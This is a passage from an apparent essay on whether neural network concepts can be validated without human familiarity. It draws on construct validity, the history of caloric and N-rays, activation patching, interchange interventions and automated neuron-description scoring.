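Spin is a stranger case, because no everyday picture of it has ever worked. In 1922 Otto Stern and Walther Gerlach sent a beam of silver atoms through an uneven magnetic field. Classical physics predicted a continuous smear, but the beam split in two. They took this as support for the existing quantum theory of electron orbits, which turned out to be the wrong explanation of the split. To explain atomic spectra, Wolfgang Pauli then gave each electron an extra property with two possible values, which he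 said classical physics could not describe. In 1925 George Uhlenbeck and Samuel Goudsmit proposed that the electron spins like a top. Hendrik Lorentz objected that the electron's surface would have to move much faster than light.

Physicists kept the idea that an electron has half a unit of angular momentum, but stopped picturing it as a spinning top. The half unit explained the doubled lines in spectra, the way magnetic fields split those lines, and the splitting of a beam of silver atoms in two. The first calculations made the gap between the doubled lines twice as large as observed, until Llewellyn Thomas found a neglected relativistic effect in 1926. Two years later, Paul Dirac's equation for the electron yielded spin without a separate assumption. The image of a spinning top helped people find the concept, but anyone who had tested the concept by how well it fitted that image would have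 rejected it.

### Caloric and N-rays

Caloric was supposed to be a fluid, made of particles that repel each other, which flowed from hot bodies to cold ones. It was a serious theory with real successes. In 1821 Pierre-Simon Laplace used it to derive a law of gases. Let ρ be the gas's density and c the free caloric in each molecule. From assumptions about repulsion he got the pressure P, and from assumptions about how molecules emit and absorb caloric he got the temperature T:

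$$P = K_1\rho^2c^2, \qquad T = K_2\rho c^2, \qquad \text{so} \quad P = \frac{K_1}{K_2}\,\rho T$$

The unobservable c drops out, leaving the correct result that, at constant pressure, a gas's volume rises in proportion to its absolute temperature. Yet caloric does not exist, so a theory can predict well even when its central term refers to nothing. This is a problem for the "no miracles" argument that Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply to networks.

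Caloric did worse when its supporters tried to measure it in several ways. William Irvine held that the caloric in a body equals its heat capacity times its absolute temperature. Water has a larger capacity than ice, so melting ice has to absorb heat to stay at the same temperature. Dividing that heat by the difference in capacities should give the distance from absolute zero to the melting point. Calculations from mixtures and chemical reactions should give the same value for absolute zero, but the estimates differed by thousands of degrees.

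Caloric theorists also held that the total amount of the fluid never changes. In 1798 Count Rumford reported that boring a cannon produced heat for as long as the horses kept turning the machine. Joule later showed that a given amount of work always produces the same amount of heat. Both results were hard to reconcile with a conserved fluid.

N-rays lasted a much shorter time. In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist in Nancy, announced a radiation that slightly brightened faint sparks and dimly glowing screens. Dozens of French scientists reported seeing it. Blondlot bent the rays with an aluminium prism and measured their wavelengths, so N-rays appeared to obey laws. Many physicists abroad saw nothing. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and secretly removed the prism in the dark, but the observer kept reporting the same spectrum.

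Repeating the experiment failed to expose N-rays because most of the people who repeated it also relied on their own eyes to detect a faint change they expected to see. Checking whether a theory yielded a correct law failed to expose caloric, because the caloric theory did yield one. The more useful checks were to measure the quantity by methods with different sources of error, and to remove the supposed cause without telling the observer. Five cases chosen with hindsight can't show that these checks always work, and scientists took decades to abandon caloric. But the cases do show that scientists could assess an unfamiliar concept without asking whether it felt natural.

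### Validating a measure with nothing to compare it to

Psychologists have faced Regnault's problem more often than physicists, since there is no true reading of anxiety or intelligence either. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the standard account of what to do. In their terms, a construct is the attribute that a test is supposed to measure. Researchers need construct validation when they have no outside measure, or criterion, that they fully trust.

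Their illustration is a questionnaire, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. As a prediction of sweating, the number speaks for itself. A psychologist who claims that X measures *proneness to anxiety* has to do more:

1. State what anxiety should and should not go with, according to current theory.
2. Name a rival, such as academic ambition, and work out where it predicts something different.
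3. Collect the data. Suppose X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims.
4. Keep the interpretation if the whole pattern fits. The correlations with tenseness and the anxiety scale support anxiety, and the missing ones count against ambition.
5. If the pattern doesn't fit, change the test or the theory. The data alone do not show which is at fault.

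Cronbach and Meehl call a system of connected laws a nomological network. In their view, saying what a construct is means stating the laws in which it occurs, and at least some of those laws must involve things people can observe. A construct's meaning is vague when few of its laws are known, and becomes more definite as researchers find more.

This can work even where no ordinary phrase covers the construct. One scale of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, came from a comparison with hospital patients diagnosed as psychopathic. Later studies found high scores among hunters who had carelessly shot someone, pupils whose classmates thought them irresponsible, and professional actors. Cronbach and Meehl invite the reader to write a short description of behaviour that fits both the hunters and the actors. Clinicians who knew the scale could predict these results, though they could not sum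 up the groups in a phrase. The recognition test leaves out this use of expertise, in which people are tested on what they predict and don't have to name the concept.

Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have followed the advice to quantify validity with such networks and that, as a result, nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) turned part of this reasoning into a table. It is used to check both convergent validity, which means that different ways of measuring the same trait should agree, and discriminant validity, which means that measures of different traits should not agree too much. The second check matters because two tests can correlate only because they share a method, such as a multiple-choice format or the same rater.

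Their classic failure is social intelligence. R. L. Thorndike had compared subtests of social intelligence (S) with subtests of mental alertness (M). Campbell and Fiske treat memory, comprehension and vocabulary as three methods, and get these correlations:

| | S memory | M memory | S comprehension | M comprehension | S vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M memory | 0.31 | | | | |
| S comprehension | 0.30 | 0.31 | | | |
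| M comprehension | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.48 | | |
| S vocabulary | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.35 | |
| M vocabulary | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

The three social intelligence (S) subtests correlate 0.30, 0.23 and 0.31 with each other, an average of 0.28. Pairs that share neither trait nor method, such as S memory and M vocabulary, average 0.33, and pairs that share only a method average 0.42. The S subtests therefore agree no more closely than subtests of different traits do, so their average of 0.28 is not evidence of convergence. The three mental alertness (M) subtests agree more closely, with an average of 0.48.

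Campbell and Fiske also ask that the correlations among traits show a similar pattern whichever method one uses. They admit that what counts as a trait or a method depends on the researcher's purpose. If we rearrange the same table to treat vocabulary as the trait and social content as the method, vocabulary shows some validity.

Anyone who claims that a network has a concept people lack is also claiming discriminant validity, meaning that the network's scores don't just measure something people already measure under another name. The concept of social intelligence failed the same kind of test.

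### Defining a term by what it does

If the laws give a construct its meaning, perhaps they can define it outright. In a paper written in 1929, the philosopher Frank Ramsey showed how to state a theory without its new terms. Take a toy theory of temperature: bodies left in contact come to have the same temperature, and gas in a sealed container presses harder as its temperature rises. Ramsey's version is that there is some quantity X such that bodies left in contact come to have the same X, and gas in a sealed container presses harder as X rises. In symbols, a theory T(τ, o) with a new term τ and old terms o becomes

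$$\exists x\; T(x, o)$$

Rudolf Carnap used this to separate a theory's claim about the world from its definitions. The Ramsey sentence makes the claim. The definitional part says only that if anything fills the role, τ does:

$$\exists x\; T(x, o) \rightarrow T(\tau, o)$$

David Lewis went further in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970). For him, τ names *the* thing that fills the role, so the definition fails if nothing fills it or if several things do. He later allowed τ to name something that nearly fills the role. His old terms are those we already understood before the theory, whether or not they describe observations.

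For a network, the old terms could be its inputs, outputs and weights, and the new term could name whichever variable rises on certain inputs and makes certain outputs more likely when raised. We could use such a definition without any intuition for the concept. But the role has to be hard to fill. The mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928 that it is almost empty to claim only that *some* relation with a certain abstract structure holds among a set of things, because such a relation always exists if there are enough things. The random directions in BERT that looked meaningful to annotators illustrate a similar danger, since something will fit a loosely described role.

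Do we need the new term at all? Hempel's *The Theoretician's Dilemma* (1958) sets out an argument that we don't:

1. Theoretical terms either establish connections between observations or they don't.
2. If they don't, we can drop them.
3. If they do, we can state the connections directly and drop the terms anyway.

The logician William Craig had shown that any suitably formalised theory has a replacement that uses only the observational vocabulary and keeps all the same observational consequences. The replacement is generally an endless and unhelpful list. Hempel rejected the third step because theoretical terms also support inductive inferences, which go beyond what we have observed. Cronbach and Meehl's questionnaire is an example. Nobody needs the concept of anxiety to predict sweaty palms from X, but a counsellor has to predict how someone will behave in situations where nobody has tried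 X, and the general concept helps with that.

### From psychological tests to network directions

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, applies one of these standards, discriminant validity, to probes of language models. Suppose T is 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it doesn't, and N is the same for the food. A probe that outputs T and a probe that outputs T + 0.5N both rank every review that praises the service above every review that doesn't. They are equally accurate, but only the second probe's output changes when somebody adds or removes praise for the food.

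Klein trained many probes on two models, using data in which the two attributes matched 90% of the time. Among the Qwen probes that were statistically as accurate as the best one, changing only the food opinion moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service. In biographies, changing only the person's gender moved a surgeon-or-nurse score by 9% to 42% of the gap between the two professions. The systematic shift mostly disappeared when the training data no longer linked the attributes. A probe's accuracy was a poor guide to whether it had this problem. The weakest part of the evidence is the screening of the edited texts, because the two language models that did it had only poor to moderate agreement with each other.

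Steering vectors are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to push its answers one way. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) compares the vector for one ethical framework with the matched vector for a competing framework, using the same score for both. The two vectors were interchangeable. A researcher who had tested only one of them might have believed that it captured its framework.

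Klein's method requires labels for the target concept, which we won't have for a concept no human holds. We can still run the discriminant half by changing one familiar attribute at a time (length, topic, tone) and checking whether the direction's score changes with it. This could show that a supposedly new concept is a familiar one, but it could never rule out every familiar concept, because someone has to think of each candidate.

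Validation methods can also favor familiar concepts in less obvious ways. *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (2026) discusses a framework for validating classifiers in which researchers check whether the features with the largest weights are conceptually aligned with the construct. A moral classifier could pass this check because it relies on "harm" and "suffering", yet still fail to tell care from fairness. An unfamiliar feature would presumably fail the check even if it were the right one. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, recommends starting from theories of *human* ability when testing models for capacities such as reasoning, partly so that the words keep their ordinary meaning. This is sensible for reasoning, but there is no such theory to start from when nobody holds the concept.

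Every case above had such a starting point. Thermometers first had to agree roughly with touch, and physicists first pictured spin as a spinning top. Cronbach and Meehl note that Alfred Binet's intelligence scale caught on because it tended to agree with schoolteachers' judgements, and that people would otherwise have discarded it. Later, psychologists trusted the scale over the teachers. Cronbach and Meehl call this the "bootstraps" effect. A rough human criterion starts the process, and better measures then replace it. But a concept that matched no human judgement at the start might never have been accepted. Researchers who study only directions that correlate with something familiar would repeat this selection.

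Scientists also chose these concepts because they wanted quantities they could teach, measure in other laboratories and use across many problems. Training, by contrast, keeps whatever helps a neural network with its task, which may be a variable with no regular connection to anything outside the neural network. The nomological network for such a variable might have to consist mostly of facts about other activations. The variable could pass every test of whether it exists and whether the neural network uses it, and still have no short description of its content.

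In other respects, networks are easier to study than people or atoms. Freiesleben observes that researchers can easily give the same language model more tasks, whereas it is hard to test the same people on many constructs. He also discusses the psychologist Denny Borsboom's stricter view that a test is valid only if the construct exists and differences in it *cause* differences in the scores. Freiesleben thinks this standard is too strict for a construct as broad as reasoning in a language model, because interpretability has mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours. The standard seems easier to meet for a single direction, since researchers can change the activation and observe the effect, which psychologists can rarely do with anxiety.

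## Intervening on the network

Researchers can change an activation while a network is running and see how the output changes. The simplest such change is ablation, which removes part of the activation. To ablate a direction, they subtract the part of the activation that lies along it and run the later layers on what is left. For example, the activation (3, 1, 4) scores 5 along the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), so they subtract 5 × (0.6, 0, 0.8), which leaves (0, 1, 0). If this hurts the network's performance more than ablating random directions does, the network probably relied on the direction. If performance hardly changes, the result is harder to interpret, because other parts of a language model sometimes compensate for what was removed. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also points out that ablating a neuron can show that a model relies on it, but not whether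 a description of the neuron is correct.

In steering, researchers push the activation along a concept vector and see whether the output changes in the way the concept's name suggests. They can get the vector from contrasting examples. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) also describes getting it by editing a machine-written description of an activation. Steering shows that a direction can influence the output, but it is weaker evidence that the network normally uses that direction, because a strong push may produce an activation that no real input would.

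Activation patching replaces an activation with one that the network computed on another input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris":

1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower sentence and store the activation of one component.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but insert the stored activation.
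3. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

Researchers can also patch a single direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. Let **v** be a direction of length 1, and let p_A and p_B be the scores of inputs A and B along it. Patching from A into B gives

$$\mathbf{act}_B^{\text{patched}} = \mathbf{act}_B + (p_A - p_B)\,\mathbf{v}$$

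The question has activation (3, 1, 4), which scores 5 along the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), and the statement has activation (4, 1, −3), which scores 0. Patching the question's score into the statement gives (4, 1, −3) + 5 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (7, 1, 1). The statement now also scores 5, and its components at right angles to the direction are unchanged.

### Interchange interventions

Patching can test an explanation if the explanation predicts what each replacement will do. Atticus Geiger and colleagues have developed this idea since 2020 under the name causal abstraction. They write the explanation as an algorithm with inner variables, then check whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

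Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, give an example from addition. The proposed algorithm adds the ones digits, adds the tens digits, and has an inner variable that is 1 when there is a ten to carry. An interchange intervention on that variable goes like this:

1. Run the algorithm and the network on 27 + 64. The carry is 1 and the answer is 91.
2. Run both on 18 + 11. The carry is 0 and the answer is 29.
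3. Run the algorithm on 27 + 64 again, but with the carry from 18 + 11. It now gives 81.
4. Run the network on 27 + 64 again, but with the value from 18 + 11 in the place that supposedly holds the carry.
5. Count the swap as a success if the network also gives 81.

The test is informative because 81 is the wrong answer to 27 + 64. A network that adds well would be unlikely to produce it unless the swap had changed something specific.

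Interchange accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the swap gives the output that the explanation predicts. For N pairs,

$$\text{interchange accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\,y_i^{\text{network}} = y_i^{\text{algorithm}}\,\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two outputs after the swap are the same and 0 if they are not.

A variable in the algorithm rarely corresponds to a single neuron, so researchers also need an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites the activation to give the variable its own coordinates. They apply the map, swap those coordinates, and apply the map in reverse. In Geiger's distributed alignment search, the map is a rotation trained to make the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. Researchers are therefore searching for a place in the network where the explanation holds, and they then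 measure interchange accuracy on new pairs.

The test does not require a name for the variable, because the algorithm needs only a rule that assigns the variable a value for each input. That rule could be a long table or an unreadable program. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) remarks that any circuit is an interpretation of itself, though not a useful one. So in principle the test can be applied to concepts that no human holds.

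### What 93 successful swaps certify

Suppose a researcher claims that the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) records whether a sentence is a question, and that a high value makes the model continue with an answer. She collects 100 pairs, each with one question and one statement, and patches the question's value into the statement. If she is right, the model should continue with an answer every time. It does so in 93 of the pairs, compared with three or four when she patches random directions instead. This is good evidence for the use claim, because something the swap carried across changed what the model did.

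A colleague then proposes that the direction records whether the sentence ends with a question mark. Every question in her set has one and no statement does, so his description makes the same 100 predictions and also scores 93. No further analysis of these results can favour either description, and that would still be true if all 100 swaps had succeeded.

To break the tie, they need swaps on which their predictions differ. They could take the value from "what time is it", typed without a question mark. She predicts that the model will answer, and he predicts that it won't. If the model answers in 18 of 20 such swaps, her description is right 18 times and his twice.

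Interventions are therefore good evidence that a network uses a variable, but they show what the variable represents only as far as the chosen swaps separate rival descriptions of it. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, say that an accuracy of 100% makes the algorithm a faithful explanation of the network's behaviour "under the set of interventions we perform". Researchers also have to think of a rival description before they can test it, which is hard when nobody has any idea what the variable might be. They have disagreed about what variables represent even in small networks trained on algebra, where they can inspect every weight.

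### From Texas to California

The standard successful case comes from Anthropic's 2025 work on attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features inside a model contribute to one another and to the output. As Šekrst and Geld recount it, the researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed a Texas feature becoming active before the model answered "Austin", but this was still only a hypothesis about how the model reached its answer. When the researchers then suppressed the Texas feature and put a California feature in its place, the model answered "Sacramento".

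The features belonged to a replacement model, which Anthropic had trained to imitate Claude with parts that can be inspected. Šekrst and Geld argue that this weakens the result but doesn't invalidate it. The researchers measured the effect on Claude itself, and an inaccurate replacement would tend to predict effects that didn't appear there.

The swap is strong evidence that Claude used an intermediate step. On its own, it is weaker evidence of what that step represents. Swapping a feature meaning "the answer is Austin" for one meaning "the answer is Sacramento" would have produced the same result. Asking for the postal abbreviation of the state that contains Dallas could distinguish these two interpretations, because swapping the state should give "CA", while swapping the answer should still give "Sacramento".

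The example also relies on familiar concepts. The researchers knew which feature to put in place of Texas, and they knew that California's capital is Sacramento. If neither feature had a name, they could still have swapped them and seen the answer change, which would support the existence and use claims. To predict *which* answer would appear, they would first have had to work out from other swaps what each feature does to the output, and then test that pattern on new questions. This is possible but takes much more work than looking up a capital, and Šekrst and Geld note that even the familiar version took a great deal of human effort for each prompt.

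### Swaps that work through a dormant pathway

A swap can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with how the network normally works. Makelov and colleagues show this with a tiny network that copies its input. Given a number x, it computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The output does not depend on the first value. The second could affect the output, but it is always zero, so the output equals the third value.

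Suppose we patch from the input 5 into the input 1. If we replace the third value, the hidden values become (1, 0, 5) and the output is 5, as it should be. Now suppose we patch along the direction halfway between the first two values, (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). This adds (2, 2, 0) to (1, 0, 1), which gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This patch also succeeds, though it doesn't change the third value, which normally carries the number to the output. It takes the difference between the inputs from the first value, which the output ignores, and uses it to turn on the second, which is normally inactive.

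Makelov and colleagues argue that the same thing happens in real language models. One of their tasks is indirect object identification, in which a model is told, for example, that Mary and John went shopping and that John handed some milk to somebody, and has to supply the name "Mary". Using distributed alignment search on GPT-2, they found a direction in one layer that seemed to record which name came first, although an earlier study had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction for the same information in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results, and this direction held up under further checks.

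In their published reply, Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as discoveries about how networks spread information over many neurons. One of their arguments is against the check for illusions, in which Makelov and colleagues remove the part of a direction that the next layer ignores, patch along the rest, and suspect an illusion if most of the effect disappears. Wu and colleagues apply this check to the third value of the copying network, which everyone agrees is the right one. Removing the ignored part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject the right direction.

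The figure of 1.8 depends on patching along a vector shorter than 1. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales the vector to length 1. In the copying network this removes the problem, because the patched values become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5 again, although Wu and colleagues say that rescaling makes the problem worse. But the direction through the dormant value also gives 5 after rescaling, so here the check can't tell the right direction from the wrong one. The example still supports their general point that a good direction can have a part that the next layer ignores.

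Wu and colleagues' objection to the GPT-2 evidence is stronger. Interchange accuracy for the directions in question was between 0.0% and 4.2%, on a task that GPT-2 gets right 91.6% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had mainly measured how far a patch shifted the model's preference between the two names, and a shift can be large without changing the answer. Wu and colleagues conclude that the search failed to find anything. This weakens the case that high-scoring illusions are common in practice, but they remain possible, as the copying network demonstrates.

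### Matching any algorithm to any network

The alignment map causes a more general problem. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map can be any reversible function, one can match almost any algorithm perfectly to almost any network that solves the same task. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations, that for every possible output, each layer has some activation that leads to it, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's steps.

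The reason is roughly that if every input produces a distinct activation, the activation contains all the information about the input. A sufficiently flexible map can then compute the algorithm's variable from the activation, even if the network never computes it. After the swap, the reverse map can produce an activation that leads to whatever output the algorithm predicts.

The experiments suggest that this is also a practical problem. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification, using an algorithm with one inner variable that records the order of the names. The smaller models never learn this task. When the map was itself a neural network, interchange accuracy reached 100% even on models with random, untrained weights. An untrained model has not learned to track who gave what to whom, so the accuracy must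 have come from the map.

They found something similar in a small network trained to decide whether two pairs of items have the same relation, equal or unequal. With rotations, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer for the two algorithms that compute an equality as an intermediate step. The drop disappeared with flexible maps, so it may not reveal where the network stores its variables. An algorithm that merely copies the first item stayed at about 50% accuracy with every kind of map, probably because even the flexible map was too small for it.

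Sutter and colleagues say their theorem relies on an extreme form of overfitting. When they tested a flexible map on sentences with names that were not in its training data, accuracy was low, though the maps did generalise to new sentences with the old names. Testing on new names therefore offers some protection against overfitting. Without a limit on the map or a demanding test of this kind, even perfect interchange accuracy doesn't support the claim that the network uses the concept.

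### Limiting the maps and the activations

One possible repair is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. During the training of the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of the simple maps rose roughly as the model's own performance improved, while the most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start. This makes simple maps look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal argument for that intuition. A rotation can find a variable only if the network stores it along straight directions, and there is evidence that networks store some variables in other ways. When nobody knows what a concept is, there is little reason to assume that the network stores it along straight directions.

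Simple maps can also find structure that isn't in the model. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues trained a map only slightly richer than a rotation to make Pythia-1B appear to follow a nonsensical rule, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones ("the woman ... are"). No competent model of English follows this rule, but the swaps strongly affected the output in the way the rule predicted. One direction in the model's activations separates masculine from feminine subjects, and another pushes the verb towards singular or plural. The model keeps these directions separate, but the map used the difference along the first to move the activation along the second.

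The carry in addition is a more worrying case, because researchers had proposed it as a plausible feature of a real model. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers correctly 99.1% of the time. Rotations failed to find a carry in it, but the slightly richer map found one that passed the swap test. When Sutter and colleagues ablated the two dimensions that the map used, accuracy was still 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.1% after they ablated random pairs of dimensions. The variable could control the answer, but the model added almost as well without it. They caution that the model may have compensated for the loss. Even so, the result is a good reason to combine swaps with ablation, since removing a variable that a network uses should usually hurt its performance.

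Another repair is to reject swaps that take the network outside its normal activations. In the copying network, the second hidden value is zero for every input, so (3, 2, 1) could never occur naturally. Sutter and colleagues report that Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless departures from normal activations, which don't affect the output, from pernicious ones, which switch on dormant pathways. Researchers can look for departures by comparing patched activations with a large sample of ordinary ones. This catches dormant pathways more reliably than parasite features. Many ordinary sentences need a plural verb, so a swap that pushes Pythia-1B towards "are" may produce a normal activation, even though it doesn't belong to a sentence about one woman.

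### How much a score of 93 can vary

A score of 93 out of 100 also depends on which 100 pairs the researcher happened to draw. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes that researchers state which inputs and swaps a claim covers and then give a confidence interval for the average over all of them. If they fix the number of swaps n in advance and draw them at random, then with probability at least 1 − δ the measured score differs from the true average by no more than

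$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 100 swaps and 95% confidence, this is 0.136, so the true score could be anywhere from 79% to 100%. If each result is either right or wrong, the exact binomial interval is narrower, about 86% to 97%.

Neither interval is valid if the researcher checks the score after every swap and stops when it looks good. Asiaee gives intervals that stay valid however often the researcher checks. The simplest allows a difference of 26 percentage points after 100 swaps, which would put the lower limit at 67%. A more complex version is narrower when the results vary little, and in his experiments it needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs to certify a claim.

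A fidelity score can depend heavily on the choice of swaps. Asiaee compressed a network that reads handwritten digits by merging 512 hidden units into 256, then tested whether the smaller network behaved like the original when he swapped values between images. When each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, the two networks agreed 98% of the time. When the chance was 50%, they agreed 56% of the time. The score also depended on how he measured agreement. In another test with heavy swapping, fidelity was 0.67 when he compared only the top answers and 0.58 when he compared the full lists of probabilities.

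Confidence intervals can't distinguish "question" from "question mark" either, since both descriptions have the same 93 successes and therefore the same interval. Asiaee says that his method reliably estimates a score but does not establish that an explanation captures the right causal structure.

### Where familiarity enters

The arithmetic of an interchange intervention doesn't depend on anyone's intuition, but people choose the candidate variable, the inputs and the output beforehand. So far they have mostly chosen variables that a person might use, such as a carry, a name's position or whether two things are equal. They choose inputs that contrast in some way they can describe, and they often measure a single word that they already expect. An experiment that swaps Mary for John and measures only the next name would miss a variable that has the same value for both names, or one that affects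 only other outputs.

Ji and colleagues illustrate the first two choices. They intervene on a classifier's input instead of its activations. For each neuron, they collect the images that activate it most, match these to concepts from a fixed list (in one version, about 3,000 common words), and have an image generator draw new pictures of each concept. If the neuron responds to the new pictures, the concept passes. For one neuron, "curly dense coat" passed with an activation rate of 0.98, while "small round beards" reached 0.26. This improves on the recognition test because a plausible label can fail. But an unfamiliar concept can't be on the list, and the generator needs words to draw it. Before looking for concepts, they also drop neurons that show no sharp peak in activation, which could exclude variables like Gemma's dense directions.

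In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) build familiar concepts into the model from the beginning. Their Steerling-8B learns directions for concepts from a library of over 33,000, which they compiled from tags on millions of documents. Anyone can then strengthen or suppress a concept by name, without searching for its direction. Whatever the library doesn't cover goes into a separate, unlabelled part of the model, where somebody interested in unfamiliar concepts would still have to find and interpret them.

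Researchers could leave fewer of these choices to human judgement. They could take unnamed directions from a sparse autoencoder, swap their values between randomly chosen texts, and compare the change in the model's full list of next-word probabilities with the change from swapping values along random directions. This might show that the model uses a variable nobody has a word for. But researchers could not learn what the variable stands for this way, because they would not be testing a prediction about how the output should change.

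## Predicting the model and predicting the world

An explanation of a network's concept can be tested with two kinds of prediction. If the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) records whether a sentence is a question, then somebody who knows a sentence's score along that direction should be able to predict something about what the model will do next. A concept may also be useful for predicting facts outside the model, such as whether a photograph shows a cat or a patient is ill. An explanation can pass one test and fail the other, because a network may rely on a variable that tracks nothing in the world, or contain one that tracks something real but has no effect on its output.

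### How much of the behaviour a concept recovers

The predictive sufficiency of a concept is the amount of the model's behaviour that somebody can recover from the concept alone. Suppose a model continues with an answer after 40 of 100 sentences. Somebody who knows nothing and always guesses "no answer" will be right 60 times. Somebody who sees only each sentence's score along the direction is right 90 times. The score has closed 30 of the 40 points between guessing and perfect prediction, so its sufficiency is 75%. In symbols, with A for the share of correct predictions,

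$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{A_{\text{concept}} - A_{\text{guess}}}{1 - A_{\text{guess}}}$$

Researchers use a similar measure for a whole sparse autoencoder. They replace the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and see how much worse the model gets at predicting text. Then they compare this with the effect of replacing the activations with zeros.

Nobody has to recognise the concept to calculate either number, but a number can easily be high for the wrong reason. The complete activation, for example, is perfectly sufficient but explains nothing. A close correlate of the concept, like the question mark in the swaps, can score as high as the concept itself. Averaging also hides concepts that matter only in rare cases.

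### Scoring labels by prediction

Sufficiency concerns the variable, and researchers also need a way to test a verbal description of it. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI turned this into a prediction test and ran it on every neuron of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. For each neuron:

1. GPT-4 received texts marked with the neuron's activation on each word, and wrote a short description of what activates it.
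2. GPT-4 then received only the description and some text, and predicted the activation on each word on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. The score was the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

A description that sounds convincing can still predict a neuron's activity badly, as most of the descriptions in OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* did. The paper reports that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had a description scoring 0.8 or more, and that most of those neurons were not very interesting.

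Even the highest-rated descriptions were less accurate than their scores suggest. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues read each description as a claim that the neuron is active on all texts that mention the concept and on no others. Among the top 0.6% of neurons by GPT-4's own assessment, a neuron was active 64% of the time when its description implied it would be. They also tested whether the neurons had the causal role their descriptions suggested, and found little or no sign of it.

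The second finding is less surprising than the first, because the score doesn't measure a neuron's effect on the output. OpenAI's example is a neuron that is active on full stops. It might cause later layers to capitalize the next word, or it might count sentences. The neuron would get the same description and the same score in either case.

A low score is just as hard to interpret. The description may be wrong, or the neuron may respond to several unrelated things. OpenAI also mentions that a neuron may represent a single concept that people don't understand or have no word for, in which case a short English description would have to fail. A correct but unusual description, such as a page of conditions, could also fail if the model that makes the predictions can't follow it. In their survey of these methods, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), Feldhus and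 Kopf point out that the score depends on a second opaque model, so a high score may reflect that model's skill at spotting patterns more than the quality of the description.

Researchers now mostly use a version that takes less compute, in which a language model reads the description and predicts which texts activate the neuron. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses it to show that a network whose neurons are rarely active is easier to interpret. For each of 100 neurons, the test had ten texts that activated the neuron and ten that did not. The average accuracy was 87% for the sparse network and 57% for an ordinary one (chance is 50%). The paper justifies the score by its close agreement with human judgements of how interpretable a neuron is.

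Choosing an automatic score because it agrees with people is a hidden test of familiarity, since the score will tend to be low for whatever people fail to recognise. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) openly defines a feature by whether humans can discern it. It scores a direction in an image classifier by how similar the direction's top images are to each other. To check their measure of similarity, the researchers used it to answer questions that people had already answered about which of two images would activate a neuron. The measure matched people's choices moderately well for the classifier's early layers and less well for later ones, so they restricted most of their analysis to an early layer. This approach makes sense for measuring interpretability to humans, but it would give a low score to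 a direction whose top images share something people can't see.

### High scores on untrained networks

A random network has learned nothing, so a good test of what a network has learned should give it a low score. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this on the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. (A transformer is the type of network behind most language models.) They trained sparse autoencoders on five versions of each model:

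- the normal trained model;
- a copy with every weight replaced by random noise of the same average size and spread;
- a copy with random weights everywhere except in the tables that turn words into numbers and back;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random numbers in place of each word, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

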